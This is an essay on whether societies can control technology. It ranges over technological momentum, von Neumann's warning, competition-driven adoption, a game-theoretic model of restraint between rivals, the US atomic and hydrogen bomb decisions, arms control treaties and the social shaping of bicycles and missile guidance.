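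In 1926 Parliament reorganized Britain's electricity supply by creating a Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid, concentrated production in the most efficient stations and imposed a standard frequency. Regions that used another frequency had to convert. The reorganization took public money and several years, but it ended an arrangement that local interests had defended for four decades.

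In a 1994 essay Hughes used the American car industry to explain what such a change needs. Until the early 1970s the industry built large cars that used a lot of fuel. Its factories and suppliers were set up to make them, and its customers were used to them. Then oil prices jumped, Congress set limits on emissions and fuel consumption, and Japanese firms offered smaller cars. The manufacturers changed course, though slowly and with many complaints. Hughes concluded that people can redirect a system with a lot of momentum if several of its parts come under pressure at once. A law or a price rise alone is not enough, because the rest of the system still favours the old course.

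Sometimes people keep the equipment and change its purpose. In 1918 the US government began a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to power factories making nitrates for explosives. The war ended long before the dam was finished. Somebody was still bound to use the dam, but its purpose was now open. Politicians argued over it for years, and Henry Ford tried to buy it. In 1933 Congress gave it to the new Tennessee Valley Authority, which used it to supply electricity to a poor region.

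The stronger claims about momentum have not held up well. *Momentum*, an explanation of Hughes's idea for students, links it to path dependence, in which an early choice closes off the alternatives, and claims that the chosen path cancels "all second chances". Its example is the electricity industry's attachment to huge central generators, even though solar power was proving efficient. Solar panels have since become one of the main kinds of new power plant in many countries, including the United States. But a large share of them are in big solar farms that feed the old grid, so the old system has absorbed solar power about as much as it has given way to it. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, extend Hughes's phases and treat momentum as a stage that mature systems can leave.

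A government can thus usually overcome momentum at home if it accepts the losses. Rivalry is harder to overcome because the government does not control the other side. Kennedy could give up the B-70 bomber partly because missiles did the same job, but he would not have given up both while the Soviet Union had missiles.

### Von Neumann on a planet that is too small

John von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb and helped found game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. He had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* published his warning about technology, *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955).

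He argued that faster machines had seldom made people finish the same task sooner, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. They had mostly let people act over a larger area in the same time. For two centuries this did little harm, since there was more territory to expand into and states could merge into larger ones. By 1955 weapons and communications reached the whole planet, leaving no room to expand. He thought existing nations would be as vulnerable in a future war as Manhattan Island would have been against the weapons of 1900.

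Von Neumann considered a ban on the most dangerous technologies and called it a "pseudosolution". He gave three reasons:

- **Useful and harmful techniques are too close together.** Governments had tried to separate secret military science from the open kind, and in his experience this worked for perhaps five years. A ban would have to last.
- **Cheating would pay.** Because the harmful techniques have military value, a country that broke the ban would gain on the others. Only a worldwide authority could enforce it, and a world able to create such an authority would already have solved its international problems.
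- **People would not accept it.** A ban on invention goes against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation. He thought people might agree to one only after the disasters they feared had happened, and noted that even the recent wars had not disillusioned them enough.

The first reason is valid but limited. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4 per cent for a power station can also enrich it to 90 per cent for a bomb. But inspectors can measure how far a plant is enriching its uranium, so a ban on one use of a technique can sometimes work even when both uses depend on the same knowledge. The second reason is the most serious, though a ban may not require a world government if countries can detect each other's cheating. The third was overstated, since most governments agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons without waiting for a biological war.

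Von Neumann preferred abolishing war to prohibiting technology, but he did not count on it, because the revulsion against war after 1918 had lasted less than twenty years. He instead recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which he said would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. This advice was milder than his position around 1950, when, according to his obituary in *Life*, he argued for attacking the Soviet Union at once.

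His forecasts are the best argument for flexibility. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be changing the climate deliberately by then. Neither happened, and a government that had reorganised itself around those dangers would have prepared for the wrong ones. He did say that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong.

The word "correct" is the weak point. Lindblom recommended small steps a few years later because small mistakes are easy to put right, but a mistake with nuclear weapons may not be. If a country had a 99 per cent chance of getting through each year safely, its chance of getting through fifty years would be only about 60 per cent. Day-to-day judgement is therefore a reasonable policy only if it makes the following years safer.

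### Competition as selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a general theory on this kind of pressure in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). The theory, military-economic adaptationism, aims to explain how technological development could look determined even if machines have no will of their own. Societies try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves, some of which bring more wealth or military strength. Societies that lack these tend to copy the societies that have them, or lose territory or influence. Eventually, most surviving societies have similar technologies, including many societies that would have preferred something else.

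Japan deliberately adopted Western technology and institutions. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and its leaders had seen what European powers had done to China. The government that took over in 1868 built railways and shipyards, introduced conscription and abolished the privileges of the samurai, the class from which most of its own members came. It could have refused to make these changes, but that looked likely to lead to foreign domination.

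The theory applies only under certain conditions, and Dafoe puts most weight on scale. Across continents and over several centuries, nearly every powerful state ended up with guns, railways and electricity, even though a historian who studies one firm over ten years will find arguments, accidents and designs that could easily have been different. Competition also has to be strong, and the technology has to make a real difference to wealth or power. The theory predicts that a modern state will have electricity, but not whether the supply will run at 50 or 60 hertz, because neither gives an advantage in war or trade.

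One objection is that countries have rarely been conquered outright since 1945, so few states now disappear because they chose the wrong technology. The pressure to compete must therefore work mostly through economic loss and fear, and fear can be mistaken. The Allies raced to build the atomic bomb against a German project that had made little progress. If states adopt weapons because of what they believe about a rival, better information about that rival might relieve the pressure. It could not do so if rivalry worked only by eliminating weak states.

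The theory can also become circular. If a technology counts as useful because it spread, then useful technologies spread by definition. Testing the theory requires a measure of competition that does not depend on which technologies spread.

### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad have such a measure in *Technological Change and the International System*. They ask why many countries adopted many technologies quickly in some periods, while adoption was slow everywhere in others. Most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad, so the main obstacle is usually resistance at home from firms and workers who would lose from the change. Milner and Solstad argue that governments overcome this resistance when they fear other countries.

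In their mathematical model, a government decides how much to support a new technology. Established firms reward it for holding the technology back, and consumers reward it for letting the technology in. The country may also get into a dispute with another, and is more likely to win if it has adopted more. The pressure from outside is

*τ* = *p* / *γ*

where *p* is the chance of a dispute and *γ* measures how unequal countries are in strength. When *τ* rises, the government supports the technology more. The firms also resist it less, since they too would suffer if the country lost.

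To measure inequality of strength, they take each state's share *s* of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use, averaged into a single figure. For *n* states, concentration is

*C* = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

*C* is 0 if four states each have a quarter of the power, and 0.6 if one has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. Over the period, it varied between 0.22 and 0.42. A low *C* means that power is spread out, which Milner and Solstad take to mean more competition, and they find that wars and military disputes were more common when it was low.

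They compared this with the yearly growth in units per person of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the average growth rate rose from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, enough to cut the time in which a technology's use doubles from about sixteen years to about twelve. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The effect grew by about 20 per cent when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. This result is expected under the theory and is hard to explain as a coincidence of trends.

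The size of the effect is uncertain. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, which gives fewer than 200 values, and those for neighbouring years are similar. The standard errors allow for similarities within each country's use of a technology, but not for events that affect every country in the same year. Milner and Solstad also ran a more convincing test on 188 yearly averages. The relationship held, but it shrank by about a third when they allowed for the spread of democracy. Two components of national strength, steel and energy use, are partly measures of technology, though the results also held without them.

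Sweden's railways show how the pressure might work. Members of parliament had rejected state funding for more than 25 years, and private promoters had failed to raise the money. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament agreed to large public investments soon after its next session began in late November. Johan August Gripenstedt, who became finance minister in 1856, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s they took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. The military use of railways had been known for years, so a new sense of danger seems to have prompted the change. However, world concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. A war among the great powers is a more obvious cause than a shift of that size, so the example is stronger evidence for the effect of fear than for this particular measure.

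Rivalry therefore seems to affect how quickly countries adopt technologies that others already have. Milner and Solstad found no sign that it affected how often people invented the twenty technologies. Countries also kept adopting technologies in calmer periods. An increase from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent is large over a generation, but it is a change in speed, and an average over many technologies cannot show whether a country could have refused a particular one.

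### A game with two countries

A simple game shows when rivals can refuse a technology together. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each would most like to be the only one with the weapon. Its second choice is that neither country has it, its third is that both do, and its last is that only the other does. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, both invented for illustration.

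| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both abstained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple version of von Neumann's second reason.

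Now suppose that they agree to abstain and watch each other. If A builds in secret, B finds out with probability *p* and then builds too, which leaves A with 1 instead of 4. Cheating is worth, on average,

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

and keeping the agreement is worth 3. Abstaining pays when 3 is more than 4 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is more than 1/3. Inspectors do not have to be perfect, and no world authority has to punish anyone. The threat that B will respond is enough.

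This depends on B responding in time. If A's head start is large enough that it still gets 2.5 after B finds out, cheating is worth 4 − 1.5*p*, and *p* has to be more than 2/3 to deter it. If A would still get 3 or more, no amount of inspection will deter it. The threshold also measures only A's incentive to cheat, not the risk to B. With *p* just over 1/3, B would still miss nearly two secret programmes in three, and few governments would accept that risk. And if A expects B to build anyway, A does better to build from the start, so inspection makes restraint possible only if the two countries trust each other enough to begin.

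The game changes again if the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it, for instance because it might escape control. In the simplest case, a lone builder suffers a harm of *d* and gets 4 − *d*. Once *d* is more than 1, building alone is worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat even without inspectors. An accident might well harm both countries, whoever caused it. With a harm of 2 to each whenever anybody builds, the payoffs are these:

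| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B abstains, A should now abstain too. But if B builds, A still does better by building, because A would suffer the accident anyway and would rather not also be defenceless. A is therefore no longer tempted to cheat, but may still build for fear of being left behind. If A thinks B will abstain with probability *q*, abstaining is better when *q* is more than 1/*d*, which here is one half. A harm of 10 would lower the threshold to one in ten.

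Collective restraint is harder when more countries are involved. If five rivals each have a 90 per cent chance of abstaining, and they decide independently, the chance that all five abstain is only 59 per cent.

A smaller danger also helps when combined with inspection. If the harm *d* is less than 1, abstaining from a secret programme is the better choice when the chance of detection *p* is more than (1 − *d*)/3. A harm of one half therefore reduces the chance of detection that an agreement needs from a third to a sixth.

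But each country acts on its own estimate of *d*, and these estimates may differ, as they do among people who argue about whether rivals could agree to slow down advanced AI. If A puts the harm at 2 and B puts it at one half, B will want to build regardless of what A does. Even if A is right about the danger, it will build too if it knows what B thinks and cannot watch B closely.

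## Whether building the bomb brought control over it

Between 1944 and 1950, American officials and scientists had to decide whether rivals could agree to forgo a dangerous weapon. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, an advantage no government has had since. If building a technology ever gives a society control over its use, it should have done so then.

### Appeals before Hiroshima

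Niels Bohr, a physicist who had worked out much of the theory of fission, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon visited Los Alamos. He expected the bomb to work and the Soviet Union to build its own before long. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before a bomb was ready, because an offer of joint control made afterwards would look like a threat. Churchill saw him in May 1944 and told him that the new bomb would merely be bigger than existing ones and would involve no new principle of war. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September the two leaders agreed in writing to reject the idea and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

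*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) groups Bohr's appeals with the later plans to hand atomic energy to an international body. But Bohr first wanted Britain and the United States only to tell the Soviet Union about the project. This would have revealed less than Churchill feared, since Soviet spies had already told Moscow about it, though it is unclear whether Stalin would have responded.

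In a June 1945 report, a group of Chicago physicists and chemists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. They predicted that an arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. Groves thought the Soviet Union might take twenty years, but it took four. Martin and Halina add that the group foresaw the difficulty of international control and the damage to America's moral authority.

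The report reached Washington too late to have much effect. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up an Interim Committee of officials and scientists to advise on the bomb, and on 1 June the committee had recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, said on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. It did advise the United States to tell the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb before using it. In July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

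The scientists who wanted restraint therefore had almost no control over the bomb's use. The government had a good deal, though its control was looser than people tend to assume. The order of 25 July let the Air Forces drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the bombing of Nagasaki did not need a separate decision by the President. On 10 August Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express permission, and presidents have largely kept that decision to themselves ever since.

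### The plans of 1946

Congress settled domestic control of the bomb with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act transferred control from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and allowed only the government to own material for bombs. Information about nuclear weapons was "born secret", meaning it was classified from the moment anyone thought of it until officials reviewed and released it.

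Scientists faced reprisals for lobbying hard for civilian control. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the FBI and a congressional committee targeted the scientists' new federation with selective leaks and claims of communist sympathies, and officials used classification to silence critics.

Secrecy was also much less useful abroad than Congress hoped. It had already backfired once, after the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on fission. Soviet physicists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. The 1946 Act ended cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the bomb and expected to keep sharing the results. British ministers decided within six months to build their own bomb.

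In March 1946, the State Department published its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Under Secretary Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible, but a board of consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, and Oppenheimer was its main scientific member. The foreword calls the report "a place to begin" rather than a final plan.

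The board argued that inspection alone would fail. If each country ran its own uranium plants and promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge its intentions, and a government that changed its mind would already have the plants. The board therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries to operate safer reactors under licence. Inspectors would then only have to look for nationally run mines or dangerous plants, which would be illegal whatever their purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would have warning and plants on their own territory to use in response.

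Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy all atomic bombs and then discuss controls. The UN's atomic commission approved the American version in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

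The main obstacle was the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners and lost the means to build a bomb while the United States still had several. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way of knowing whether anyone was secretly making more. Hatz cites Boudreaux's view that Moscow saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and adds other causes from another study, including excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Better terms might not have been enough, though. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and it is hard to imagine him letting an international body run plants on Soviet soil. The American monopoly did not help, because it made the offer look unfair.

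### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, then urged his colleagues to go ahead with the "Super", a bomb in which an atomic explosion would set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to do so.

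The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October and advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The members were not certain that anyone could build it, and warned that nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding one. But they gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of success within five years, and objected mainly to what the bomb would do. Once the fusion reaction started, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted, and no military target was big enough to need such a bomb.

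The members also doubted that it was good value as a weapon. They expected a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing ones to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The reason is that the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy *E*, so the area *A* grows as

*A* ∝ *E*^(2/3)

A bomb a thousand times as powerful as an ordinary atomic bomb flattens about a hundred times the area, while a thousand ordinary bombs could in principle flatten a thousand times the area. Ordinary atomic bombs were therefore more efficient for all but very large targets.

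All eight members present opposed a crash programme, but they disagreed about what the government should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped this example would limit the totality of war. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made a more practical proposal, that the President invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors, and that the United States could answer any violation with its atomic bombs.

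This nearly meets the condition that makes restraint possible in the rivalry game, which is that a cheater must expect to be caught before its lead becomes decisive. Acheson, then Secretary of State, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. His question is a strong objection to the majority's plan, but it does not answer Fermi and Rabi, who were not relying on example.

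In the same report, the committee recommended more plants for bomb material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not asking for general restraint. It also recommended work on "boosters", which use a little fusion to improve an ordinary atomic bomb.

### Truman's order

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed it, while Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and go ahead if that failed. The Commission's memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), estimated that hydrogen bombs might not add much to the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Smyth added that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

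The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) disagreed, writing in November that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from building one. They thought these considerations decisively outweighed any moral objection. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise to do so. He also pointed out that in June 1945 the Interim Committee's scientific panel, some of whose members were now his opponents on the advisory committee, had recommended studying fusion because it might make bombs a thousand times more powerful.

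By January the argument had reached the newspapers. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* notes that the *New York Times* ran a long article on the 18th and that, on the 29th, the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee called for the project to proceed. Two days later Acheson, Lilienthal and the Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, took their recommendation to Truman in a seven-minute meeting at the White House. According to an official's later account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

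Truman's order on the hydrogen bomb was less definite than the public thought. *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023) summarises his letter to Lilienthal, which told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that work would "continue" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

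But the letter also called for simultaneous work on the means of delivery, according to acting Defense Secretary Foster in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. The paper behind the order, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, had raised the question of whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions, and the programme did. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman approved preparations for production. In July, with the Korean War under way, Truman (1950) asked Congress for $260 million for new plants. A month later, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was still impossible to say whether any hydrogen bomb would work.

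### The design that worked

The design Truman's advisers had argued about was a bad one. An atomic bomb was supposed to ignite one end of a long cylinder of deuterium, and the reaction would then spread down it like a flame. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that starting the reaction would take far more tritium than expected. Tritium is a rare form of hydrogen, which reactors had to make instead of plutonium. Even once started, the reaction would probably die out.

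Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Edward Teller saw that the bomb's radiation, which travels ahead of the blast, could compress the fuel. They later disagreed about who deserved the credit. The United States tested the design in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, with an explosion about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

The hydrogen bomb is a less clear example of control over building a weapon than the atomic bomb. The government ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make, and got it because two people had an idea that no order could have guaranteed. Oppenheimer later said he did not think the country would have had the bomb by 1954 without the good ideas of 1951.

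In April 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer testified at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. The charges against him included having opposed the hydrogen bomb. In the transcript, which Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the board that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about its uses only once it has worked. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He also said he could not easily imagine his committee writing the same report in 1949 if it had known what it learned by early 1951.

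People often quote this as a confession that scientists cannot resist an elegant problem, but the rest of his testimony supports a second reading. He insisted that the committee had objected to the weapon because it disliked it, not because it thought it impossible, and that he had feared an American programme would set the pace for an imitative Soviet one. In similar testimony reported in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, the physicist Luis Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer saying in 1949 that if the United States built the bomb, the Russians would too. Oppenheimer told the board that, with the insight of 1951, the committee would have found it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon from the enemy and would have recommended going ahead at full speed. On this reading, a workable design mattered because the Soviet Union could find it too. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the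 Building of the H-Bomb* gives the same reason for his change of mind.

He was also defending himself against a charge of obstruction, so he had good reason to make his later support sound natural. One exception to the rule about sweet problems was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb.

### Rivalry, momentum or technical appeal

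The timing suggests that rivalry drove the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Physicists had known of the idea for the weapon since 1942, and Teller had been keen on it throughout. While the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, the work stayed small, and Oppenheimer recalled no great military interest in bigger bombs. Truman gave his order five months after the Soviet test ended that monopoly, even though the design had not improved in those months and the laboratories had not grown much.

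The hydrogen bomb's technical appeal can't explain why Truman ordered its development in January 1950, because the design at the time was clumsy and probably would not have worked. It does help explain why the scientists' opposition faded after 1951. Oppenheimer testified that his committee never again raised the moral and political questions once Truman had decided, but that it kept doubting the programme would succeed until Teller and Ulam found a workable design.

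Momentum, the tendency of a large organisation to push for more of what it already does, is harder to judge. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers and most of its commissioners opposed the hydrogen bomb, which momentum should have led them to support. But they also asked for more reactors and more atomic bombs, so the arms programme as a whole clearly had momentum even if this weapon did not. After January 1950, the hydrogen bomb went from a feasibility study to a production programme within months. The new plants did not commit the government to it, however, because they could also make material for atomic bombs or power stations.

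Rivalry explains why Truman felt he had to respond to the Soviet test, but not why he chose this response. He could have tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, or the secret approach to Moscow that even Dean and Strauss favoured, but his government tried neither. Herbert York, the first director of the laboratory founded in 1952 to work on the bomb, later examined what the United States would have lost by waiting. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he judged the advisory committee basically correct. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons that drew partly on fusion in August 1953, but did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. The United States had already tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons in 1952.

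Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and would have gone ahead. York and Sakharov could both be right. American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet bomb, but the United States could probably have waited for evidence of one without much danger. Truman's advisers had good grounds for believing that restraint would not stop the Soviets, and they concluded that the United States could not wait. In the politics of 1950 that was more or less true, since few presidents would have wanted to explain to Congress why the Russians had a hydrogen bomb and the Americans did not.

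### What governments did control

The optimists have much better evidence from the years that followed. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though nuclear states have fought long, unsuccessful wars against opponents that had none, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Fear of retaliation explains why the two countries never used nuclear weapons on each other, but it is a much weaker explanation for why neither used them in those wars. They more likely held back because of a growing sense that such weapons were unacceptable.

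The United States also kept its nuclear weapons under civilian control, though with lapses. In 1948 Truman refused to hand the stockpile over to the armed forces, and from the early 1960s engineers fitted weapons with coded locks. But in the late 1950s Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and the public learned of it only decades later.

Luck may also have played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts one officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of firing it. Eighty-one years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a high annual risk but weak evidence against a moderate one. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have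 been less than 2 per cent, but at 1 per cent a year it would have been about 44 per cent.

The test ban of 1963 began with a failure of control. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with about two and a half times the expected energy, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about fallout helped push the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union into negotiations. They could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell an underground test from an earthquake, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. The treaty ended most fallout, though France and China stayed out and tested in the air for years afterward. It did not slow the arms race, and the two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before, nearly all underground.

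The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the optimists' best case. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. Under the treaty, countries without the bomb accept inspections and promise not to acquire one. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear states to negotiate disarmament. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

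It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved, because the countries that most wanted a bomb could refuse to sign, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. North Korea signed and later left. Iraq signed and ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. American protection and pressure also mattered, and the pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Building the bomb thus gave the United States some control over who else would build one, since it could offer allies protection that made a bomb of their own less necessary.

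But that influence did not extend to the Soviet Union, its main rival. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The United States could not have secured this agreement through its monopoly in 1946, and it needed Soviet cooperation to get it in 1968. Control over the bomb's use came from a second effort, which involved diplomats and inspectors as well as weapons designers and took more than twenty years.

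Control over the bomb also needs renewing. The nuclear states have about 12,000 warheads, down from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s, partly because of treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Either country could exceed the old limit fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. No such treaty has ever covered China, which had about 600 warheads by 2025 and was adding more.

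## Technologies that were stopped or redirected

Treaties and inspectors dealt with a bomb that already existed. A society would have far more control if it could decide a technology's form while engineers were still designing it, or decline to build it at all. Social shaping is the view that a technology's form and course result from choices and conflicts among social groups. If that is right, even a long technical trend depends on people who might stop keeping it going.

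### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Under this rule, a sociologist can't explain physicists' belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays are real, since that kind of explanation wouldn't work for N-rays, which some physicists once believed in but which do not exist. For machines, the rule means that "it worked better" doesn't explain why a design won, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

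Their best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s riders turned the front wheel directly with the pedals, so a bigger wheel went further with each turn. Young sportsmen liked the speed of the high-wheeler and tolerated being thrown over the handlebars. Other people wanted a safe way to get around, and a machine with two equal wheels suited them better. Feenberg points out in *Democratic Rationalization* that the two designs shared the market for years. The high-wheeler looks like a clumsy early stage only because the other design won and got all the later improvements.

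The air tyre helped settle the bicycle's design. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, and few people liked it at first. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, sporting cyclists didn't see vibration as a problem and others thought the tyre ugly. Then riders began winning races on it, and the sporting cyclists accepted it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call this kind of agreement "closure". *The Social Construction of Technology* explains that designers stop changing a device once the groups that matter accept that it works for them.

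The history of the bicycle is good evidence that inventions don't follow a fixed order, but weaker evidence that people control technology. Solid tyres would have lost races to air-filled ones whatever people thought of them. The safety bicycle prevailed through the choices of thousands of riders and makers, so the outcome was open, but nobody directed it. All these groups wanted some kind of bicycle, so their disagreement over its design is weak evidence on whether a society could have refused bicycles altogether.

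*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* objects that Pinch and Bijker say too little about the wider society and how a group comes to count as relevant. For example, farmworkers had no say in the design of California's tomato harvester.

Legislatures sometimes redirect technology. When Parliament debated limits on factory work in 1844, opponents said that shorter hours for women and children would be "fatal" in competition with foreign manufacturers. Feenberg notes that they treated child labor as a requirement of the machines. Parliament imposed limits anyway. Employers ran their factories more intensively, children eventually went to school instead, and British industry survived. The law left the machines in place but changed how owners could use them, and the change lasted despite foreign competition.

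### Why missiles became accurate

The first American intercontinental missiles, around 1960, typically missed by a mile or more. By the late 1980s the best could land within about 100 metres of the target. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, had interviewed many of the engineers. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he attributed the improvement to institutions and politics, and argued that it was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

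Part of his evidence concerns the choice of missile guidance. An inertial system measures a missile's movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers, so it needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam. In the late 1940s some physicists doubted that it could work over long distances, and the early Atlas missiles steered by radio from the ground. Charles Stark Draper, who ran a laboratory at MIT, persuaded the armed forces to pay for inertial guidance and taught many of the officers who later bought it.

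The Air Force needed very accurate missiles to hit Soviet missile silos, but the Navy planned its first submarine missiles to threaten cities, which required much less accuracy, and pursued high accuracy only later. Around 1970, several senators feared that very accurate missiles would tempt one side to strike first, and they helped hold back funding for such missiles until the government changed its policy in 1974.

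MacKenzie's most persuasive evidence comes from airliners, which began to use inertial navigation at about the same time. The error of airliner systems stayed near one nautical mile per hour of flight because that was good enough to find an airport, and manufacturers competed on reliability and cost instead. The same basic technology therefore became much more accurate only where customers paid for accuracy.

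A defender of Dafoe's theory could attribute this to military competition, since both superpowers made their missiles more accurate. Rivalry probably does explain why both countries kept improving their missiles, but strategy and organisation explain why they improved accuracy in particular. Accuracy is an advantage only to a government that plans to hit silos, and one that only wants to deter an attack can do without it.

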